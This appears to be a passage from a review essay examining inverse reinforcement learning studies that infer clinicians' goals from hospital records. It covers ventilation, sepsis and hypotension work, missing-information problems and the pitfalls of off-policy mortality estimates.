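The calculation comes within 2% of every reported figure without using any prescription data. The inferred reward therefore seems to reflect mainly how common each state was, which is weak evidence of what the doctors wanted.

The researchers also checked the inferred reward by computing its best policy, which did not closely resemble the doctors' policy. It prescribed a single drug type for severe patients and a combination of four for medium patients. The added counts may have contributed to this, because they give a treatment that no severe patient received a one-in-three chance of moving such a patient to medium. That chance could look better than the recorded results of the treatments doctors used.

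### Ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they give during ventilation. The model has eight actions, each combining ventilation on or off with one of four sedation levels. They first tried the Abbeel–Ng algorithm, but it did not converge. They attributed this to features that depend on the length of stay, which varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of care. They then used Bayesian IRL, as Asoh and colleagues had, but learned the Q-values directly from the logged transitions.

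The reward has seven components, based on a Pennsylvania hospital's guidelines for removing the breathing tube. Only the weights are inferred.

| Component | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in those signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it with oxygen-related readings outside the limits | 0.08 |
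| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. However, the printed formula adds the ventilator term instead of subtracting it, and the weights cannot be negative, so the largest weight rewards keeping the patient on the ventilator. The conclusion about ventilator time may stand if the sign is a misprint, but it is backwards if the program used the same sign.

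On 141 held-out admissions, the policy for the inferred reward matched the clinicians' combined action 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy that gave all seven components equal weight. Policies for three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of the time, so the data rule out some rewards but barely distinguish a weight of 0.28 from one of 0.14.

Matching on the ventilator decision alone was 99.7%, but a rule that repeats the previous setting could do nearly as well. The average training admission has about 504 ten-minute steps, so if the ventilator goes on once and off once in that time, the rule is right 99.6% of the time.

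The study's main claim, that clinicians attend more to physiological stability than to oxygen readings, is based partly on which features the policies use most. Age, heart rate and breathing rate ranked highest under both the inferred and the equal weights, so IRL was not needed to find this pattern. The inferred policy also matched sedation decisions better for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once (63.4%) than for those whose treatment the researchers classed as expert (44.5%).

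### Vasopressors and antibiotics in intensive care

Lee and colleagues applied their deep successor feature network to vasopressor doses in sepsis. Its policy matched the clinician's dose group 79% of the time, compared with 39% for LSTD-μ and 36% for SCIRL. The imitator that supplied its starting policy matched it 80% of the time, so inferring a reward preserved the imitator's performance on these records but did not improve on it.

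They then plotted the learned reward against three measurements. When blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low, the reward was high for a large dose and low for no dose. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible. But a reward that scores the dose directly can repeat what doctors do, such as giving the drug when pressure is low, without showing why they do it. The plots would look much the same whether doctors were trying to protect the kidneys, prevent death or follow a protocol.

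Counterfactual IRL avoids this problem by making the reward depend on predicted outcomes. Bica and colleagues applied it to 6,631 intensive-care patients who received antibiotics. Reducing temperature had the largest weight in the reward, followed by white blood cell count. Abnormal values of either can indicate infection, and the researchers note that doctors also check that both have returned to normal before stopping antibiotics. The policy matched 83.4% of doctors' decisions, while the best alternative, an ordinary predictive model that used the patient's history, matched 77.5%.

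The weights still cannot represent a target range. In a linear reward, if cooling a patient from 40°C to 37°C is good, cooling her from 37°C to 34°C is equally good. The ranking may fairly summarize what prompts doctors to prescribe antibiotics, but an optimizer could not safely use it as a goal.

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to patient records. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they describe it as policy learning with a constraint on the reward that the policy implies. Accurate predictions of treatment would therefore be more direct evidence for the learned policy than for the inferred reward.

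### Low blood pressure: where the studies can be compared

Several groups have studied the treatment of hypotension (low blood pressure) with fluids and vasopressors. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez adapted adversarial IRL to logged data by replacing rollouts with recorded transitions from similar patients who received the same treatment. They interviewed intensive-care doctors, who tended to think in categories such as "acceptable" and "concerning". Their reward function therefore divides each of five measurements into low, medium and high, with boundaries learned from the data, and assigns a value to each of the 243 combinations. With a penalty applied, only about 73 combinations had values clearly different from zero.

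The reward was lowest for patients with low blood pressure, little urine and a fast heart rate. An intensivist who reviewed it agreed with the overall direction and with the boundary for low urine output. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, though he thought it might mark a situation that doctors act early to avoid. He disagreed with some intermediate values, which sometimes penalized poor creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, more than poor blood pressure. These values also changed order between runs, while the extremes stayed stable.

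The readable reward was less accurate, matching 64% of decisions, compared with 71% for an unrestricted neural network and 74% for the imitation policy from which training started.

Chang and colleagues compared a linear reward with one that adds up a separate curve for each predicted measurement. Both matched about 75% of clinicians' decisions, but their slopes often had opposite signs. The linear reward rose with lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, and fell as patients became more conscious. Its policy gave only fluids, whereas the clinicians also gave vasopressors. The researchers think a linear model compensates for curved relationships by reversing the signs of the weights on correlated features.

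Such an error reduced performance in a simulated sepsis task with a known, curved reward, where the linear version earned −6.45, the curved version −0.89 and the expert −0.88. This difference could not appear in the hospital test because a penalty keeps both policies close to a behaviour clone early in training. Without that penalty, the curved version's matching rate fell from 75% to 13%.

Bovenzi and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to 4,488 patients with hypotension from a newer edition of MIMIC. Their reward assigns a number to each of the 200 clusters, so the table compares average measurements in the 25 highest-reward and 25 lowest-reward clusters.

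| Measurement | Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | Chang and colleagues, curves | Chang and colleagues, linear | Bovenzi and colleagues, best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | Low is bad | Best between about 65 and 100 | Higher is slightly better | 69 and 75 |
| Heart rate | High is bad | Slower is better | Slower is better | 79 and 95 |
| Lactate | Stable is good | Above 2 is bad | Higher is better | 2.0 and 4.5 |
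| Consciousness (15 is fully alert) | Not used | Higher is better | Lower is better | 14.8 and 14.2 |

Apart from the linear model, the studies broadly agree that clinicians favour states with a slower heart rate and normal lactate. The cluster study's results for blood pressure are less clear, partly because its worst clusters include both very low and very high values. The agreement is encouraging, but all the data come from one hospital, and the two editions of the database cover overlapping years. Chang and colleagues also judged their curves by how well they matched clinical guidelines. If researchers prefer the more plausible of two equally accurate rewards, its plausibility is no longer independent evidence that IRL worked.

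The studies also agree that doctors want their patients to be healthier, which nobody doubted. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez began with a harder question, how an intensivist balances raising blood pressure against the risk of shock from the drug. None of the studies' rewards includes the dose, so they can represent that risk only through later changes in the recorded measurements.

The sepsis findings are harder to compare because the studies concern different treatments and one study's results are unstable. Bovenzi and colleagues analysed 6,224 sepsis patients and found a faster average heart rate in the best clusters than in the worst, 91 against 81. When they repeated the analysis with half the patients removed, the best clusters had the slower rate, 86 against 94. The best clusters in the repeat analysis also consisted of patients breathing pure oxygen, which is hard to interpret as a treatment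 goal. Patients in Bovenzi and colleagues' worst clusters had unusually low temperatures on average, whereas Bica and colleagues found a preference for reducing temperature. Doctors who want temperature in a normal range could produce both results.

### When a clinician's goal changes during a case

All of these studies infer one reward for everyone. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) observes that clinical IRL assumes clinicians' behaviour encodes a coherent reward. But a doctor may focus on keeping a patient alive on the first day and on withdrawing drugs by the third, and her colleagues may have different priorities.

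*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) relaxes the assumption of a single, fixed reward in stages. EM-EDM allows different demonstrations to follow different rewards. It alternates between sorting the demonstrations into groups and fitting a policy to each group with the energy-based imitation method of Jarrett and colleagues. THEMES also lets the reward change within a case. It divides each patient's record into periods in which the measurements follow a similar pattern and learns policies for the different kinds of period. On three clinical datasets and one from education, THEMES outperformed every method it was compared with, including hierarchical ones.

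That is good evidence that treatment patterns change during a case, but the doctors' goals may not have changed. Suppose doctors give fluids to 90% of patients with low pressure on the first day and to 30% of similar patients on the third. In the soft-optimal model, the value of giving fluids has fallen by about 3. The doctors may have changed their priorities, or they may have been equally wary of excess fluid throughout while the patients accumulated more of it. If the state omits accumulated fluid, both explanations fit the data equally well. Adding it to the state and checking whether the apparent shift disappears would help distinguish them.

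Islam's later methods also use the quality of the demonstrations. HALIDE gives better cases more weight, and adding weaker cases without ranking them by quality made its results worse. CCHAL assigns credit to individual decisions and learns partly from cases that ended badly. It outperformed HALIDE and the other baselines on three sets of clinical records. When outcomes are used this way, the reward reflects which decisions preceded good results as well as what clinicians were trying to do. The dissertation's only live trial took place in a classroom, so the clinical results are retrospective.

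### From describing clinicians to recommending treatment

Asoh, Lee, Bica, Srinivasan, Chang and their co-authors mainly aimed to describe clinicians. Other researchers use the inferred reward to judge or change treatment, which requires stronger evidence. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes between systems that generate hypotheses, those that support a clinician and those that control a device. It argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require.

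As a step towards judging care, Bovenzi and colleagues infer a consensus reward from all the clinicians, discard the half of the patient histories that depart from it most, and infer the reward again. The discarded histories were no more likely than the retained ones to end in death in hospital, for either condition. When only a fifth of the histories were kept, the favoured hypotension clusters looked sicker in some respects, and their average heart rate rose from 77 to 103.

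They also conclude that Black patients with hypotension would gain more from consensus treatment than White patients. The difference was 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). The gain measures how far a patient's treatment was from what most clinicians at this hospital did, so it could help auditors find cases worth reviewing, but it does not establish that consensus treatment would improve patients' health.

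Yu and colleagues go further and suggest that their ventilation weights could lead to new treatment protocols. Their reported results measure agreement with clinicians, which cannot show that departing from clinicians' decisions would help. *OMG-RL* (2024) similarly infers a reward from clinicians' decisions to guide doses of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. It argues for IRL on the grounds that earlier rewards often relied on a single measure of clotting time, while clinicians consider much more.

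Recent work on sepsis also draws rewards from sources other than clinicians' actions. *TECM* (2025) designs a reward for heparin treatment because a reward based only on the final outcome gives too little guidance during treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns objectives from clinical narratives. Comparisons between patients' courses of treatment can provide a reward even when the treatment was imperfect, whereas ordinary IRL assumes clinicians' decisions were close to optimal.

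The choice of reward can determine whether a recommended policy appears to save lives. Yu, Ren and Liu (2019), in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, pointed out that researchers define rewards for sepsis inconsistently. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) compares policies trained on seven versions of the reward. Estimated mortality under these policies ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. One set of reward components gave the worst result when used alone and the best when combined with another set. These are estimates from past records, and no patients were treated according to the policies.

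## Limits of evidence from hospital records

Clinicians see and hear things at the bedside that never reach the database. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives an example with two treatments. Doctors always give A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL could infer that B has the higher reward and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time, even though every decision was right.

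### A symptom missing from the chart

Missing information can also change what a clinician appears to value. Suppose a drug relieves breathlessness, which a doctor values at 4, and has side effects she values at −1. The chart records blood pressure, which the drug doesn't affect, but not breathlessness. The doctor is soft-optimal, so she treats 95% of breathless patients, who gain 3 on balance, and 27% of the others, who lose 1. If 80% of patients with a certain blood pressure are breathless, she treats 82% of all patients with that blood pressure.

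The record shows no effect from the drug, so the soft-optimal model can explain her choices only by giving treatment itself a reward about 1.5 higher than waiting ($\log(0.82/0.18)\approx1.5$). She appears to value the drug for its own sake, although she actually sees it as a burden worth accepting for the relief. A policy that maximizes the inferred reward would treat everyone with that blood pressure. At a hospital where only 10% of these patients are breathless, it would average −0.6 per patient by her values, which is worse than treating nobody.

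Information missing from the record also distorts dynamics models. In a simulation from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025), the doctor could see patients' frailty and other illnesses, but the record omitted them. A model that ignored these factors predicted single steps well, but its errors grew quickly over longer histories. Even so, a model that corrected for them led to a policy with only about 1.4% more return in this simulation.

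Analysts can also lose information that the chart does contain. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, grouped sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy aimed at survival. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. A reward defined on clusters, like the one Bovenzi and colleagues inferred, could be just as sensitive to the starting points.

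### Measuring how much information might be missing

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' choices to look optimal. They start with a reward $\bar r$ that applies to all patients and give each patient history $n$ its own adjustment:

$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are reference states. A positive $z_{n,k,a}$ makes treatment $a$ more attractive for that patient in states near $\mu_k$.

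The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of a patient's coefficients. It counts once per history, so one hidden fact can explain many decisions without adding to the total for each one. The form of the adjustment must be fixed, because a method that could also learn a multiplier for $z$ could make $z$ arbitrarily small by enlarging the multiplier.

The ideal solution has the smallest total perturbation that brings the mismatch with the doctors' actions below a chosen level. The algorithm approximates this solution in two phases.

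1. Set every $z$ to zero. Fit the shared reward and a Q-function by making the logged actions likely and penalizing Bellman errors.
2. Freeze the shared reward and fit the $z$ coefficients, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty discourages changes to the Q-function at $z=0$, so that improvements in fit come from the perturbations.

| Test | What the learner saw | Actions matched, ordinary IRL | Actions matched, with perturbations | Average size |
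|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
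| Low blood pressure, MIMIC-IV | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Low blood pressure, MIMIC-IV | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Low blood pressure, MIMIC-IV | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden facts mattered. One hidden fact that controlled two turns required about the same perturbation as one that controlled a single turn, while two independent facts required more than twice as much. In the hospital data, adding weak predictors barely changed the perturbation size, but adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to information relevant to the decision.

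The figure of 5.63 for the full hospital record is harder to interpret because the method assumes that doctors are near-optimal, and doctors who make mistakes or have different aims would also need perturbations. The method fits each patient's coefficients to that patient's own decisions, so the higher match rates measure fit rather than prediction. With 30 reference points and four actions, each patient has 120 coefficients for an average of about 59 decisions, although the penalty pushes many of the coefficients towards zero.

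The method also does not correct the shared reward. In the breathlessness example, the first phase would still assign the drug a reward of 1.5. The method can detect missing information only when that information leads doctors to treat patients with similar records differently. If every patient with that blood pressure were breathless, the doctor would treat 95% of them, and a shared reward of 3 for the drug would explain this with almost no perturbations.

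### Learning from imperfect decisions

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions were sound but question whether the records are reliable. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that some logged decisions were mistakes.

1. A rule developed with clinicians flags non-optimal decisions. For diabetes, it flags a treatment if both HbA1c and fasting blood sugar then rose. One of two sepsis rules counts up to three signs of deterioration and flags a decision if the count exceeds the average for similar patients.
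2. A "bad" policy copies the flagged decisions. A "good" policy learns to resemble the remaining decisions and differ from the flagged ones, and an intermediate policy copies an equal mix of the two.
3. The three policies choose treatments for the recorded states of other patients. The method then learns a reward that ranks the good policy's choices first and the bad policy's last.
4. A deep Q-learning algorithm trains a new policy on this reward.

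For sepsis, the best version had an estimated mortality of 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best alternative and 21.4% for the clinicians. For diabetes, the estimated share of patients with high HbA1c was 58.2% for the best version, 66.4% for the best alternative and 73.6% for the clinicians.

The learned reward depends heavily on the rule in step 1, so it reflects the researchers' view of good care as well as the clinicians' aims. Comparing the three policies on the same patient also can't show how desirable a state is, because all three versions of the patient's history contain the same states.

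The sepsis rule in step 1 is supposed to flag a treatment decision only when a better option was available. But it compares each patient's result with the average instead of comparing the treatment with its alternatives. Suppose that, whatever the doctor does, 40% of similar patients show one sign of deterioration and the rest show none. The average count is then 0.4, so the rule flags the decisions for every patient who shows a sign, even though no other treatment would have helped.

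### Differences between clinicians

Bovenzi and colleagues use agreement among peers rather than outcomes to identify poor decisions. They reason that hospitals may not assign patients to clinicians at random, so a doctor with worse outcomes may have sicker patients. Their approach assumes a clear consensus, which they acknowledge often doesn't exist. An inaccurate first estimate of the reward could also lead them to discard useful cases.

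Suppose half the doctors in a unit always start with fluids and the other half always start with vasopressors. An analyst who fits a single reward function to all their decisions would conclude that every doctor is indifferent between the two treatments. The pooled record would look the same if all the doctors chose at random or if they were responding to an unrecorded symptom. Recording who made each decision would reveal the two groups, but if the groups saw different kinds of patients, that might explain their choices instead of a difference in preference.

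### Treatments that doctors always or never give

If doctors always give a treatment, their choices put only a lower limit on how much they prefer it. Suppose all 200 patients in some condition received a drug. At 95% confidence, the chance of withholding it could be as high as 1.5%, so in the soft-optimal model the drug's Q-value is at least 4.2 higher than that of withholding it. The same records would fit a difference of 50, or a hospital protocol that left the doctors no choice.

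Gaps in the records can also lead an algorithm that optimizes treatment to make serious errors. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the data, these patients usually got aggressive treatment and often died, so the untried option looked better. Recommendations also depend on which treatments the algorithm can choose. When intubation was the only option, the algorithm recommended it more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when the researchers added other treatments.

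### Agreement with held-out decisions

Matching held-out decisions shows that a model predicts what clinicians do under the conditions in the log. In the breathlessness example, always treating patients with that blood pressure matches 82% of the doctor's decisions, and no rule based on the chart alone can do better. However, the reward behind this rule incorrectly represents her reason for treating them.

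High agreement can also hide bad recommendations. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes policies that reduce support when guidelines call for more, a failure that common error measures do not detect. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checking the resulting recommendations against guidelines. Analysts could test a reward similarly, for example by checking that it falls when blood pressure becomes dangerously low. This would catch violations of known medical principles but could not confirm how a doctor weighs competing goals.

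### Expert review

Statistics alone cannot show that a record contains every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians to review the whole process, including the choice of states. Before anyone fits a reward, a clinician could point out that breathlessness is missing.

Clinicians' approval of the finished reward weights is weaker evidence because a reward that only repeats usual practice can still look sensible, as with Lee and colleagues' vasopressor plots. The review would be more informative if clinicians had to pick out the reward fitted to the real records from others fitted to shuffled records.

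### Off-policy evaluation and mortality

Many researchers also use off-policy evaluation to estimate mortality under a new policy. The common method, importance sampling, reweights recorded histories, as relative entropy IRL does. Each weight depends on how likely the new policy is to choose the recorded treatments, compared with how likely the clinicians were to choose them. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a history gets zero weight when the clinicians departed from that recommendation even once. If they had an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of 13 decisions, only 5.5% of histories would keep a non-zero weight. In a test set of 3,855 sepsis patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 had non-zero weights. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

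This selection can make a terrible policy look good. One estimator gave a policy of never treating anyone a higher rank than the clinicians' policy, because it used only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that withholding treatment from critical patients could score well for a similar reason, and it omits off-policy evaluation.

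Estimates based on a fitted model use more of the data but can be too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues' model estimated the value of its own policy at about 70, on a scale where 50 corresponded to no deaths. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that both importance sampling and a learned model overrated a poor policy in a sepsis simulator, where researchers could check the estimates against the policy's actual performance.

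Even in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of only 0.21% for importance sampling. A different method, which fits the new policy's value to logged transitions, suggested an improvement under one reward (p = 0.0002), but the study attributes such apparent improvements to confounding.

Smart Imitator's results need the same caution. Its best sepsis policy had an effective sample of 860 treatment steps, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians. Smart Imitator's mortality estimates come from grouping patient histories by expected return and calculating the death rate in each group. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that used such groups to convert a policy's estimated return into a mortality rate.

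Converting a policy's estimated return into a mortality rate can make the policy look better than it is, because patients with milder illness have both higher returns and lower mortality. Suppose mild cases have a return of 8 and a mortality of 5%, while severe cases have a return of 2 and a mortality of 35%. If an evaluation overestimates a new policy's average return as 8, the conversion predicts 5% mortality for all patients, even if the policy helps none of them.

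Perera and colleagues present plots in which mortality is lowest when the clinician's dose matches the recommended one. Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves when the recommendation was a random dose or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the pattern.

Even a perfect mortality estimate would not reveal clinicians' aims. A doctor may accept a slightly higher risk of death to spare a patient a burdensome treatment, and a reward based only on survival would misrepresent her aims. Whether an individual patient survives is also a noisy measure of the quality of care. As *medR* (2026) notes, a robust patient may survive poor decisions, and a very ill one may die despite good decisions.

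### Narratives, overrides and interviews

Discharge summaries contain clinicians' own assessments of how treatment went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, a language model rated these summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a reward to give higher totals to better-rated stays. On 150 summaries, the model's ratings agreed with those of three clinicians almost as closely as the clinicians' ratings agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.910 and 0.917, respectively). The reward had a correlation of 0.48 with days free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for a mortality-only reward. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, the correlation was close to zero.

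This is evidence that the ratings carry useful information, but they are judgments made in hindsight. The researchers also built the priority of survival into the scale by placing every survivor above every patient who died.

One study compared policies trained on different rewards by measuring whether patients did better when clinicians' actions were closer to each policy's recommendations, after adjusting for severity. Standard off-policy evaluation can't make this comparison fairly, because it scores every policy under one chosen reward. The study describes its results as associations, not causal effects. Some associations can also follow automatically from what a policy recommends. If it recommends low doses, the treatment of patients who received high doses will differ most from its recommendations.

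Clinicians' responses to recommendations could provide more direct evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from cases in which clinicians override an AI system's advice. An override shows which option the clinician rejected as well as which one they chose. The paper distinguishes five possible reasons for an override: information missing from the chart, genuine disagreement, practical constraints, an institutional protocol, and lack of skill or confidence. Only genuine disagreement should change the reward directly, while missing information is a reason to expand the recorded state.

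Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the reasons. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors refer heart-failure patients to a specialist because they lack the confidence to start a recommended drug. A simple preference model would rate the drug as a bad choice. Singh and colleagues would give less weight to clinicians with less skill in that area, but they estimate skill partly by how well the current reward predicts each clinician's choices. A doctor who is right to disagree could therefore get a low skill estimate. They propose checking the reward against patient outcomes, but this brings back confounding. Their framework has no published validation results yet.

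Researchers can ask doctors about their reasons directly in interviews and think-aloud studies. *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (2004) analysed what general practitioners said while deciding whether to prescribe, to learn which information mattered and why doctors decided differently on the same cases. Giving every doctor the same case avoids the problem of unrecorded symptoms. But doctors may act differently under pressure, and Bovenzi and colleagues argue that interviews and surveys miss implicit parts of decision-making.

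Learning patients' own priorities also requires separate evidence. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* notes that clinical IRL does not include patients' stated preferences. Some other methods the paper reviews use patient surveys to weigh outcomes such as survival and quality of life.

### Rewards as descriptions that clinicians can challenge

An inferred reward can still be useful if researchers treat it as a hypothesis about how clinicians practice. Benac and colleagues defend this descriptive use of IRL and suggest that a large perturbation should prompt better data collection or more caution in later analyses. Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring hospital records would be like telling clinicians to learn only from their own experience. They recommend modest uses of the records, such as suggesting small changes to existing practice for further study.

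In the breathlessness example, the analyst could show the doctor that the model gives the drug a reward of 1.5 although nothing in the record improves. The doctor might reply that she prescribes it for breathlessness. The hospital could then start recording that symptom, and the analyst could fit the reward again. If she is right, the new estimate will be a net reward of 3 for breathless patients and −1 for the others. If the estimate is still the same for both groups, her explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.
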